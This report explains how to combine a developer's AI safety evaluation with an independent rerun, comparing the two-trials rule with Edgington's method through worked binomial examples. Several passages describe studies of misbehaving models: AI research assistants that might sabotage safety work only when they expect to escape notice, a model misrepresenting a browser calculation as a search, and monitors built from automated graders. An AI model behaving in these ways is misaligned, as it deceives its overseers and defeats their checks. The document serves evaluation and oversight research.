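# Combining a developer's safety evaluation with an independent rerun: the two-trials rule and Edgington's sum of p-values

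## Developer evaluations, external reruns and what sign-off asks of them

Before a company releases a frontier AI model (one of the most capable general-purpose systems of its day), its staff test whether the model could help someone do severe harm and whether its safeguards hold. Often an outside body also tests the same model. When both tests bear on one safety claim, someone must decide from the two results whether to sign off, which means accepting the claim as replicated.

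Drug regulators have long faced a version of this problem. They usually want two successful trials before they approve a drug, and under their convention, the two-trials rule, each trial must succeed on its own. Researchers who study replication have an alternative, Edgington's method, in which the assessor adds the two studies' p-values (a measure of evidence, explained below) and accepts the claim if the sum is small enough. The two rules lead to the same verdict for most pairs of results, but they can differ when one result is slightly too weak to pass alone and the other is strong.

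Developers run two broad sorts of test. A dangerous-capability evaluation measures how well a model performs tasks that matter for severe harm, such as designing a pathogen or breaking into a network. The claim is usually that the model stays below some threshold. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic judged that the model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but also, "with some uncertainty", that it could not substitute for the rare experts needed to make a new one. A safety-property evaluation measures what the model does rather than what it can do, such as whether it refuses a harmful request or secretly sabotages work its user has given it. Here the claim is that the bad behaviour is rare enough.

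### Checking the work, rerunning the test, building another

The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how the industry body's member developers use outside evaluators. Some evaluators review the developer's methods and reasoning, some rerun the developer's test with the same prompts and scoring, and others bring a test of their own. Only some of these approaches produce new evidence in the statistical sense.

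For gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, OpenAI asked outside assessors to review its methods and results instead of repeating its tests. Its staff had fine-tuned the model for harm to estimate the worst that a malicious user could get out of it. *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) explains that OpenAI chose a review because few organisations outside the large labs have the infrastructure for such work. OpenAI changed its fine-tuning procedure in response to the assessors' comments. A review like this can catch a design flaw that a rerun would miss, because a badly designed test will give the same wrong answer twice. But it collects no new data and so produces no second p-value, which means that neither the two-trials rule nor Edgington's method can be applied.

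A rerun yields a second p-value for the same claim, but it is hard to arrange. The evaluator needs a near-identical version of the model and full documentation, including exact prompts and scoring rubrics, which the Frontier Model Forum concedes is often difficult to get. Reruns reveal mistakes in the original execution that a reader of the methods would miss. Evaluators seldom repeat a whole suite, and more often pick results that are surprising, critical for safety or close to a decision threshold.

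A new test also yields a p-value, but for a related claim, and the difference between the claims can matter a good deal. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) give an example in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* OpenAI tested its model o3 on questions about troubleshooting virology experiments, written by the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, in a format where the model picks one correct answer. Both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested the two models in a harder format, where the model must pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% against o1's 35%. Both results may be correct, since the easier format may have stopped distinguishing between strong models. But an assessor who treated the second test as a repeat of the first would be combining evidence about different claims.

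### Practice in late 2026

Plain reruns are hard to find among published cases. OpenAI, for example, defines its independent evaluations as open-ended work in which outside teams apply their own methods, and the resulting documents tend to present the developer's tests alongside the outside teams'. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives most of a chapter to the company's own alignment tests, followed by separate entries for the UK's AI Security Institute and for Apollo Research, an evaluation organisation.

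One example is GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers its own biological evaluations at length. SecureBio got access to the model on 26 October, delivered preliminary findings four days later and finished its report on 13 November. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) reports that SecureBio ran its own benchmarks on an early variant with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, and that this variant rarely refused requests on a benchmark about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied an updated variant, which refused every request. Because SecureBio repeated the test on a changed model, the second result shows that the fix worked on that benchmark but does not replicate the first result. SecureBio refers readers to a full technical report for its benchmark results, methods and limitations.

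An independent evaluator would need OpenAI's help to repeat some of its tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes the company's account of an exploratory test that uses 21 experimental results from seven academics, who had not yet shared them publicly. A rerun of that test would need those results.

In a second case, the independent evaluator METR (2026) assessed how far Claude Mythos 5.2 could do AI research before Anthropic released the model. METR had access to the model through an interface and to information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire and an interview with a researcher. It concluded that the model was "a substantial step above" an earlier one on verifiable tasks, based mainly on the model's strong performance on a single task and on what Anthropic had told it. Anthropic could review and edit the text before METR signed off on it. The conclusion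 is an expert judgement with no sample size or margin of error, and it is not a wholly separate second result because it draws partly on the developer's own information.

In its card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic summarized METR's findings as "consistent" with its own assessment, and it used the same word for external testing in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5. Consistency is a weak standard because a test too small to detect anything is consistent with almost any claim. Two strong results that differ slightly, however, might not count as consistent.

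The AI Security Institute's study of research sabotage comes closest to the form that a safety claim needs. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) simulated scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and could sabotage safety research. They tested four models from Anthropic and OpenAI, including a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, using Petri, an open-source auditing tool in which one AI model simulates the user and environment for another. An automated grader flagged a few cases of sabotage. The researchers reviewed a subset of these by hand, judged all of them to be false alarms, and reported no instances of sabotage. They acknowledged that a model might sabotage only when confident of escaping notice. Their text gives rates, such as how often each model mentioned that it might be under test, but no trial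 counts or confidence intervals, so readers can't tell how many trials the finding of no sabotage rests on.

Developers' reports often have the same gap. Reed and colleagues compared three model reports from spring 2025, by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with a published checklist for reporting chemical and biological tests. All three companies had used some version of the virology test, but only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals for it. None of the three stated concretely what result would have overturned its conclusion. This second omission matters more for replication, because an assessor cannot judge whether a claim has passed again if nobody defined a pass. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a submission checklist for a leading AI conference, with one item on whether every numerical safety claim comes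 with a measure of uncertainty.

### Who has promised a rerun, and who can demand one

Developers' safety frameworks, which set out how they will manage severe risks, contain little about replication. Stelling, Murray and colleagues scored twelve of these frameworks on 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and revised the assessment in spring 2026. On third-party replication of evaluations, Anthropic scored 50%, OpenAI and Amazon 25%, and the other nine companies between 0 and 10%. Even the highest-scoring companies keep discretion over whether outsiders take part. The scores cover written commitments, and a company may do more or less than it has promised.

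All twelve companies scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators write up their findings without interference, a criterion that matters just as much for the statistics. OpenAI reviews and approves its assessors' publications, which it says is for confidentiality and accuracy. In a pilot in early 2026, METR secured better terms from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, none of which had a right to approve the public report. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) records that any of the four could still have withdrawn silently partway through. A p-value keeps its usual meaning only if readers would have seen it whatever the result. If unfavourable reruns can go unreported, the favourable ones that are reported are weaker evidence than their p-values suggest.

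Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any US state, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. In the European Union, developers can sign a code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories agree to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time, but Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the code does not define "appropriate". They also note that the AI Security Institute and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. They add that independent replication depends on stable access to the same model, even after the developer has moved on to a newer one.

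Britain's AI Security Institute relies on companies' goodwill because it has no legal power to make them share their models (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). Companies can withdraw that goodwill for reasons that have nothing to do with the institute. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

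A duty to admit auditors or grant access does not establish how to combine two results, and no agreed technical standard does either. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledged in August 2025 that prescribed standards for third-party assessment did not exist. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) called the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors "nascent". In October 2026 the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* still treated formal standards as yet to come, and the institute said it had no wish to mandate requirements. Anyone who wants a numerical criterion for replication has to borrow one from another field, along with that field's vocabulary.

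### The statistical vocabulary

Suppose a developer claims that its model complies with fewer than 5% of requests for help with a certain kind of attack. The null hypothesis, which the evidence has to count against, is that the model complies with 5% or more. So for a safety claim, the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe, and the burden of proof falls on whoever wants sign-off.

A tester now sends the model 100 such requests, and it refuses them all. If the true compliance rate were exactly 5% and the responses were independent, the chance of 100 refusals would be 0.95^100, or about 0.006. Higher compliance rates would make this chance smaller, so 5% is the rate to test against. The 0.006 is the one-sided p-value, the probability of a result at least as favourable to the claim as the one observed if the claim were false. It is not the probability that the model is unsafe, which would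 also depend on how plausible the claim was before the test.

The calculation shows why omitting the number of trials is a problem. If the tester had sent only 20 requests and the model had refused them all, the p-value would be 0.36, meaning that an unsafe model would refuse all 20 more than a third of the time.

The assessor fixes the significance level, α, in advance. It is the largest p-value that will count as a success, and a common choice for one-sided tests is 0.025. A Type-I error is rejecting a true null hypothesis, which here means passing an unsafe model. A test at the 0.025 level keeps the chance of this error at or below 2.5%, provided its assumptions hold.

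Power is the chance that the test succeeds when the claim is true. In the example, 72 straight refusals are the fewest that give a p-value under 0.025, and a single lapse in 72 requests raises the p-value to 0.12. A model whose true compliance rate is only 1%, well within the limit, gets through 72 requests without a lapse with probability 0.99 to the power 72, or about 0.49, so it fails the test roughly half the time. If an outside evaluator runs an independent test of the same size, the chance that both succeed is about 0.24. More requests would raise the power, but time with a model before its release is often short.

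### A near miss and a strong rerun

Let p_o be the p-value of the developer's evaluation (o for original) and p_r that of the rerun (r for replication). Suppose the developer sent 70 requests and the model refused all of them. Then p_o is 0.028, just above the 0.025 threshold, and two more refused requests would have brought it below. The outside evaluator sends 100 new requests to the same model, which refuses them all, so p_r is 0.006. This combination is not unusual, because evaluators tend to rerun results that are close to a threshold.

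The claim fails the two-trials rule because one of the two results failed. Under Edgington's method, the assessor adds the unrounded p-values and accepts the claim because their sum, 0.0335, is below the limit of about 0.035. Both rules are applied to the same data, 170 refusals out of 170 requests. An assessor who sees the numbers and then accepts the developer's result because it missed by so little no longer has a threshold of 0.025, or any threshold that an outsider could name. The assessor must choose the rule before seeing the results, based on how often each rule would let an unsafe model through.

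## Stating the claim and turning each evaluation into a p-value

Turning a finding such as "we saw no dangerous behaviour" into a p-value requires choices that can matter more than the choice between the two-trials rule and Edgington's method.

### The error that the test limits

For sign-off, the null hypothesis is that the model is unsafe: its harm rate (the share of requests to which it gives a harmful answer) is at or above a stated limit. The significance level then caps the chance of passing an unsafe model. A tester can make failing to reject a false null hypothesis almost certain by collecting very little data, because the significance level does not cap the chance of that error.

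Epidemiologists face the same choice when they declare a population free of a disease. *Using Auxiliary Information to Improve Wildlife Disease Surveillance* puts the burden of proof on the declaration, so the null hypothesis is that the disease is present at or above a threshold. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) frame language model certification the same way, with the null hypothesis that the failure rate is at or above a tolerance.

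Suppose a developer does the reverse and takes "the harm rate is at most 1%" as the null hypothesis. It sends 30 requests and reports significant evidence of danger only if the p-value is 0.025 or below, which requires at least three harmful answers. A model with a harm rate of 3%, three times the limit, gives two or fewer about 94% of the time. If an outside evaluator repeats the test with 30 new requests, both will report no significant evidence of danger about 88% of the time, and the unsafe model will appear to have passed twice.

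### Two empty searches are not a replication

Researchers have counted this kind of agreement as success in several large replication projects. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which repeated preclinical cancer experiments, included 15 effects that the original studies had treated as null results. By one of its criteria, a null result replicated if neither study reached significance, and 11 of the 15 passed. Pawel, Heyard and colleagues (2023), in *Replication of "null results"*, reanalysed the 15 pairs with an equivalence test, which checks whether the data rule out effects larger than a chosen margin. They used a generous margin of 0.74 standard deviations and required both studies to pass at the 5% level, which only four pairs did. For 11 pairs to pass, the margin would have to be more than two standard deviations, which they call unrealistic.

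One of the 11 was a 2011 study by Dawson and colleagues. The original and the replication both estimated large effects, but from so few samples that neither was significant. The equivalence test gave p-values of 0.75 and 0.88, because both estimates lay outside the margin. The project had replicated an inconclusive result. As Pawel and colleagues point out, anyone can meet this criterion with a small enough replication, and nothing limits how often it leads to a false claim that an effect is absent.

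The repair is to test against the margin instead of against zero. Micheloud and Held (2023), in *The replication of equivalence studies*, work this out for pairs of studies. To show that an effect is negligible, a researcher runs two one-sided tests, one against the null hypothesis that the effect is at least δ (the margin) and one against the null hypothesis that it is at most −δ. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value for equivalence. Under the two-trials rule, this makes four one-sided tests in all. In another pair from the cancer project, a 2011 study by Goetz and colleagues and one of its replications, the p-values for equivalence were 0.14 and 0.005. The pair therefore failed, although the project had counted it as a success. (Pawel and colleagues measured the effect on a different scale and got 0.06 and 0.04, a much nearer miss.)

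A safety claim needs only one side of this, since nobody objects to a harm rate far below the limit. The one-sided version is called a non-inferiority test, after drug trials that aim to show that a new treatment is not worse than an old one by more than a set margin. It works for scores as well as counts. Suppose a developer compares novices who use its model with novices who have only a search engine, and decides in advance that an advantage of 5 points on a laboratory-planning test would be too much. The model's users score 2 points higher, with a standard error of 2. This difference has a one-sided p-value of 0.16 when tested against zero, so the developer could truthfully report no significant uplift. But the difference is only (2 − 5)/2 = −1.5 standard errors from the margin, which gives a p-value of 0.067 for the non-inferiority test. The data do not rule out an advantage of 5 points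 at the 0.025 level, and a second study with the same result would not rule it out on its own either.

Existing methods for judging replications can use such p-values unchanged. In *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*, Köppe, Micheloud and colleagues (2025) examined 29 drug trials that other researchers had tried to reproduce from insurance records. Eighteen were non-inferiority trials, and for these Köppe and colleagues calculated both p-values assuming that the true effect equals the margin. They then applied the two-trials rule and a newer alternative to these p-values, much as they did for ordinary trials.

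### When the claim is that a capability is present

Some evaluations support the opposite claim, that a model has a dangerous capability. The null hypothesis is then that the capability is absent or below a threshold, and a Type-I error is a false alarm, which may delay a release or lead to unnecessary safeguards. Missing a real danger could do far more harm, but this set-up puts no upper limit on the probability of that error.

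Requiring two confirmations makes that error more common. If each evaluation has an 80% chance of detecting a capability the model has, and the two are independent, both will detect it only 64% of the time. If an alarm from either one were enough, the chance of detection would be 96%, and the chance of a false alarm would rise from 2.5% to about 4.9%. A second confirmation also takes time, during which people may already be using the model. It seems more sensible to act on the first alarm and use the rerun to decide whether to lift the precautions. Lifting them amounts to claiming that the model is safe, so the null hypothesis is again that it is unsafe.

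How much evidence an alarm needs depends on whether it concerns what a model can do or how often the model does it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, notes that one reproduced harmful output can be strong evidence that a model is capable of producing it, while any number of clean runs is little evidence that it is not. But one harmful answer does not show that the harm rate exceeds 1%. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens* makes the same point about disease surveys. If all the tests are negative, officials can conclude with measurable confidence that prevalence is below a given threshold, but they cannot conclude from a single positive that it is above the threshold.

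Many results support neither claim. If a model gives harmful answers to 3 of 360 requests, the p-value for "below 1%" is 0.51 and the p-value for "above 1%" is 0.70. Given that evidence, an assessor should refuse to sign off on the model but should not declare it dangerous.

### Two running cases

This report uses two hypothetical cases to compare the rules. In both, the claim is that a model gives a harmful answer to fewer than 1% of requests of a stated kind.

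Call the limit L, the number of requests n and the number of harmful answers x. If the true harm rate is exactly L and the answers are independent, the number of harmful answers follows a binomial distribution. The one-sided p-value is the probability of x or fewer:

p = Σ C(n, k) · L^k · (1 − L)^(n − k), summed over k from 0 to x,

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k requests out of n. With no harmful answers, only the term for k = 0 remains and the p-value is (1 − L)^n, which for a 1% limit is 0.99^n.

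| Evaluation | Requests | Harmful answers | p-value | Upper limit on the harm rate (97.5% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, developer | 360 | 0 | 0.0268 | 1.02% |
| Case A, rerun | 600 | 0 | 0.0024 | 0.61% |
| Case B, developer | 380 | 0 | 0.0219 | 0.97% |
| Case B, rerun | 380 | 0 | 0.0219 | 0.97% |

The last column gives the harm rate at which the p-value would be exactly 0.025. A result passes on its own when that rate is at or below the 1% limit. The two-trials rule accepts only Case B, although Case A has more clean answers (960 versus 760). Edgington's method accepts only Case A.

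With a 1% limit, an evaluation needs at least 368 answers, all of them clean, to bring the p-value below 0.025. The developer in Case A had only 360, so it could not have passed on its own, however safe its model was. It might have planned 368 requests and lost eight to technical faults, which is harmless only if the faults were unrelated to the model's answers. The rerun could still pass with one harmful answer among its 600, which would raise p_r from 0.0024 to 0.017. A tester needs at least 555 requests to be able to pass with one harmful answer.

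The table also shows why the limit has to be set before anyone sees the data. If the assessor in Case A moved it from 1% to 1.03%, p_o would fall to 0.024 and the developer's result would pass. Hardly anyone would object to a limit of 1.03% in itself. Pawel and colleagues want researchers to set the margin before either study begins, or to report how the conclusion changes with the margin if it is too late for that.

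### What the formula takes for granted

The formula treats each request as an independent draw. But test sets often contain families of requests written from one template, and a model that refuses one member of a family tends to refuse the others. A standard correction divides the number of requests by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of a family and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 1.9. The developer's 360 requests then count as about 189 independent ones, and p_o rises from 0.027 to about 0.15. Kaur regards this correction as a rough guide and prefers a beta-binomial model, which lets the harm rate vary from family to family. That model gives a p_o of about 0.08, still well above 0.025.

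A claim about harm rates also has to state what counts as one trial. Kaur discusses a disclosure for Anthropic's earlier model Claude 2, in which testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. This gives a rate per prompt, but users receive single responses, and nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published figures. The difference can be large. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to the open model Llama-3.1-8B. When they took only the model's most likely answer, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful one, but when they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% produced at least one.

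Finally, the p-value applies only to requests and conditions like those in the test. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations using OpenAI's model GPT-5.4 to forecast how often it would misbehave in real use. For "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its browser as a calculator but acts as though it had run a search, the forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and the real figure was 35.2. If the limit had been 10 per 100,000, the forecast would have been well below it, while the real rate was more than three times the limit. Williams and colleagues attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated and the real environment. A rerun in the same simulated environment would probably have repeated the error and produced a small p-value.

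### How rare a harm can a test rule out?

Kaur calculates how many clean trials it takes to keep the chance of passing an unsafe model below 5%. The table also gives the numbers for the 0.025 level used here.

| Limit on the harm rate | Clean trials needed at 0.05 | Clean trials needed at 0.025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 368 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 3,688 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 36,887 |
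| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 368,887 |

Each tenfold reduction in the limit requires about ten times as many trials, and under the two-trials rule both the developer and the outside evaluator have to run them. The largest of the eight public test suites that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 items. AdvBench, a widely cited set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough for a 1% limit, but a model with a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 would give no harmful answers on it 59% of the time.

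Kaur also derives a sample size from how far a clean result should shift an assessor's opinion. Take an unsafe harm rate h and a lower, acceptable rate s. The probability of n clean answers is (1 − h)^n for the unsafe model and (1 − s)^n for the acceptable one. Dividing the first by the second gives the factor by which a clean result changes the odds that the model is unsafe. To bring this factor down to τ, the tester needs

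n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − h)/(1 − s)], which is roughly −ln τ / (h − s).

With h at 1% and s at 0.5%, it takes 458 clean answers to cut the odds to a tenth. The developer's 360 in Case A cut them to about a sixth, and the 600 in the rerun cut them to about a twentieth. The developer's factor of about a sixth is much larger than its p-value of 0.0268. For a clean result, the two are equal only when s is zero, that is, when the alternative is a model that never gives a harmful answer. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time is much harder to distinguish from one that does so 0.5% of the time than from one that never does.

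For this reason, the rarest harms cannot be assessed by counting alone. By Kaur's formula, even 100,000 clean trials cannot halve the odds that a model is unsafe when the unsafe rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000 and the acceptable rate is half of that. At a million requests a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean ten harmful answers daily. For such harms, Kaur thinks developers should stop building larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence.

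OpenAI has enough traffic to go further than most developers. Before looking at how GPT-5.4 had behaved in use, Williams and colleagues registered the hypothesis that no new type of misbehaviour would occur at or above a detectable rate. They had about 700,000 conversations, allowed for up to ten new types, and assumed that their audit would catch any type that appeared at least ten times. A type that occurs in 0.00286% of conversations would appear about 20 times in such a sample, with only a 0.5% probability of appearing fewer than ten times. The chance of missing at least one of ten such types is therefore at most 5%. The audit found no new type. This is a real test, and its null hypothesis is correctly that a new type does occur at a detectable rate. But it assumes a perfect audit, and the main evidence for that assumption is that the method would have caught one fairly common misbehaviour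 in an earlier model. Williams and colleagues also say that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of 1 million.

Testers can estimate rare failure rates with fewer samples than counting requires by making failures more likely and correcting for the change. Angell and colleagues alter a model's internal activations so that it misbehaves more often, sample from the altered version, and weight each answer by how probable it would have been from the original. With 500 samples they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. Because the estimate is weighted, the binomial formula no longer applies, and the p-value has to be computed from the estimate's standard error. An outside evaluator would also need access to the model's internals, which developers of closed models seldom give.

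Using skilled attackers is another way to make failures more likely. Kaur counts a whole campaign by an expert as one trial, because each attempt builds on the last, so a campaign of 100 attempts adds 1 to n, not 100. A campaign that finds no failure can still be strong evidence of safety if such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models and seldom against safe ones. To check this, the tester has to run the same kind of campaign on a model known to be unsafe, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report the result.

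### When another model grades the answers

The p-values for Cases A and B assume that no harmful answer went unnoticed. In practice, another language model often grades the responses, because hundreds of thousands are too many for people to read. It misses some harmful answers and flags some harmless ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) shows that the raw score from such a grader is generally biased, and corrects it with error rates measured on answers that people have also labelled.

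Feng and colleagues build the correction into the test itself. Let the sensitivity be the share of harmful answers that the grader flags, and the false-positive rate the share of harmless answers that it flags. A model exactly at the limit L will then have a flag rate of

false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) · L,

and the tester compares the observed flag rate with this figure instead of with L. Because the two error rates are themselves estimates from a small human-labelled sample, Feng and colleagues lower the bar further by an amount that reflects the uncertainty in them. A poorly calibrated grader thus makes sign-off harder to get.

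When harms are rare, even a safe model can struggle to pass this test. Suppose a grader catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. With a 1% limit on the harm rate, the threshold for the flag rate starts at 2.88%, while a model that never does anything harmful has a flag rate of 2%. Suppose the tester has 10,000 graded answers, plus a human-labelled sample of 100 harmful and 400 harmless ones. At the 0.025 level, allowing for uncertainty lowers the threshold to about 1.5%, so a perfectly safe model would usually fail. The tester would need about 1,100 labelled harmless answers to give that model an even chance of passing. By Feng and colleagues' criterion, if the true harm rate were 0.5%, the tester would do better to ignore this grader and test on the human-labelled answers alone.

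Feng and colleagues' theorem allows the chance of a false sign-off to exceed the chosen level by a term that shrinks only with the square root of the sample sizes, including the number of labelled failures, although they describe the error control as a finite-sample guarantee. They acknowledge that the normal approximation may be imprecise for rare failures and suggest exact methods for such cases. Their simulated example uses a limit of 25%, far above 1%.

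For harms this rare, it is simpler to have people check every flag. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* uses this approach for polio in Nigeria. Investigators follow up each positive result until they can confirm or dismiss it, so the analysis only has to allow for missed cases. In a model evaluation, if reviewers check every flag and confirm none, the p-value is (1 − sensitivity · L)^n. With a sensitivity of 90%, the p-values in Case A become 0.039 and 0.0044, and both p-values in Case B rise from 0.022 to 0.032, which is above the threshold. The smallest number of clean answers that can pass rises from 368 to 409.

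A tester can measure the grader's sensitivity only on answers known to be harmful. Souly and colleagues found it hard to tune their grader without confirmed cases of sabotage. Reviewers who look only at flagged transcripts cannot find what the grader missed. A tester can instead plant known examples of sabotage among the transcripts and count how many the grader catches. This gives only an estimate of the sensitivity, so a careful tester puts a lower confidence limit into the formula and adds to the p-value the chance that this limit is too high.

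## Applying the two-trials rule

Under the two-trials rule, an assessor accepts a safety claim only if p_o and p_r are each at most α, usually 0.025. Suppose the model is in fact unsafe. By the definition of a significance level, the developer's evaluation will then pass it with a probability of at most 0.025, and so will the rerun. If the two evaluations are independent, so that a lucky run of answers in one makes a lucky run in the other no more likely, the chance that both pass it is at most

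0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625, or 1 in 1,600.

This is the overall error rate, the chance of accepting the claim when it is false in both evaluations. When the evaluations count harmful answers, the true rate is usually a little lower, because no whole number of requests gives a p-value of exactly 0.025. In Case B, a model with a 1% harm rate would give 380 clean answers in one evaluation with probability 0.0219, and in both with probability 0.00048, or about 1 in 2,100. At a 2% harm rate, the chance of clean answers throughout both evaluations is below 1 in 4 million.

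An assessor can also combine the two results into a single p-value, max(p_o, p_r)², which depends only on the larger of the two. The larger p-value is squared because, when the model is exactly at the limit, two independent p-values are both below x with probability x² (or slightly less, for counts). *Beyond the Two-Trials Rule* (Held, 2023) gives this combined p-value as a special case of a formula for any number of trials. The assessor accepts the claim if the combined p-value is at most 0.000625.

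### Where 0.025 comes from

The one-sided 0.025 level is half of 0.05, the usual level for a two-sided test, which counts surprising results in either direction. A drug regulator deciding whether a treatment works uses only the favourable half because it cares only about errors in the treatment's favour. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) calls the 0.025 level "common" but does not derive it. The agency may expect a stricter level when earlier evidence for a drug is weak, and may accept a looser one when, for example, a disease is rare and fatal and has no treatment.

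The agency wants a stricter level because the share of wrong approvals depends on how many of the candidates are good. The same is true of models. Suppose every unsafe model has a harm rate of 1%, every safe one has a rate of 0.1%, and a model passes an evaluation if it gives clean answers to all 368 requests. If half the models submitted are unsafe, about 3% of those that pass one evaluation will be unsafe. If nine in ten are unsafe, the figure is about 24%. Requiring a second pass lowers it to about 1%, which is still much higher than the error rate of 1 in 1,600, because the error rate is the chance that an unsafe model passes both evaluations.

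Nobody chose the 0.025 level with catastrophic risk in mind. It applies equally to a claim about rude answers and a claim about help with a pathogen unless the assessor changes it. A stricter level takes fairly little extra effort when the evaluation consists of automated requests. To bring the overall error rate down to 1 in a million, each evaluation would have to pass at the 0.001 level, which takes 688 clean answers instead of 368. With less than twice the testing, an unsafe model becomes about 600 times less likely to pass both evaluations by luck. However, more safe models would also fail: one with a harm rate of 0.1% would pass both evaluations about 25% of the time instead of 48%. These error rates cover only luck in sampling, so if there is a 1% chance that both testers used a faulty grader, it makes little difference whether the calculated rate is 1 in 1,600 or 1 in a million.

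### Case A fails and Case B passes

Case A fails because the developer's 360 clean answers gave a p-value, p_o, of 0.0268, just above 0.025. The combined p-value is 0.0268², or 0.00072, and it would be the same if the outside evaluator had sent 6,000 requests or 6 million. No rerun can make the claim pass, because p_o is already fixed.

Case B passes with a combined p-value of 0.00048, on 200 fewer requests in total than Case A. If both testers had drawn their requests from the same population, an assessor could pool the answers, and the evidence in Case A would then be clearly stronger. A model with a harm rate of 1% would produce 960 clean answers in a row with probability 0.00006, and 760 with probability 0.0005. The claim in Case A would have passed easily if the two testers had split the same 960 requests equally.

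The developer itself could still repair Case A by sending the eight missing requests to the same model. If all eight answers are clean, it has 368 in a row, which an unsafe model achieves less than 2.5% of the time, whether or not anyone looked at the results after 360. This holds only if 368 clean answers in a row was the developer's only way to pass. A developer that would have responded to a harmful answer by extending the test to 555 requests, where one harmful answer is allowed, has a second way to pass. Its chance of passing a model at the 1% limit is then about 3.9%, even if it never needed the extension. An assessor needs a plan written beforehand to tell the two developers apart, because their data can be identical.

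### The case against a double threshold, and the case for it

Held criticizes the two-trials rule as a "double dichotomization". The assessor reduces each result to a pass or a fail and then combines the two verdicts, which discards most of the information in the p-values. Two p-values of 0.024 pass, while a pair of 0.026 and one in a billion fails, although almost nobody would think the second pair is weaker evidence.

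The rule also rejects many true claims, because both tests have to succeed. Even when each trial has 90% power, a working drug passes both only 81% of the time.

Defenders of the rule start from the FDA's old demand for two studies, "each convincing on its own". A second study is meant to test whether the first result holds up elsewhere, and it can't do that if a strong enough first result decides the outcome. This can easily happen under other rules. Suppose the limit is 1% harmful answers, a developer reports 2,000 clean answers, and an outside evaluator then finds 3 harmful answers in 100, three times the limit. Pooling the results gives 3 harmful answers in 2,100, with a p-value of about one in a million, so the claim passes. Fisher's method, a standard way to combine p-values by multiplying them, has the same weakness. Held calculates that at an overall error rate of 0.000625, one p-value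 below about 0.00006 guarantees success whatever the other study finds. With a 1% limit, a developer could reach that p-value with about 970 clean answers, and the claim would then pass whatever the rerun found.

Under the two-trials rule, a developer can't make up for a poor rerun by running more tests of its own. This matters more for AI evaluations than for most pairs of studies, since the developer decides how large its own test is and has an interest in the outcome. But this is only a reason for having some ceiling on each p-value, which Edgington's method also has, and not for setting it at 0.025 rather than 0.03 or 0.035.

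The rule's other advantage is simplicity. A developer knows before it starts that it needs 368 clean answers, and the outside evaluator faces the same standard whatever the developer found. They don't need to agree on how much weight to give each result, which they might well argue about after seeing the results.

### Two trials in American drug law

The two-trial standard dates from the 1960s, according to BioPharma Dive. Congress required "substantial evidence" that a drug works, from "adequate and well-controlled investigations", and the FDA generally took this to mean at least two. The statutory definition contains no significance level, but regulators and companies usually apply the requirement by using a level of 0.025 in each trial.

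In 1997 Congress allowed the FDA to accept a single trial together with "confirmatory evidence", which could be data on how the drug works or trials of a related drug. According to the notice introducing its 2026 draft, the agency then issued a guidance in 1998 with examples of such evidence, a draft in 2019 with more on rare and untreatable diseases, and another draft in 2023 devoted to the single-trial route.

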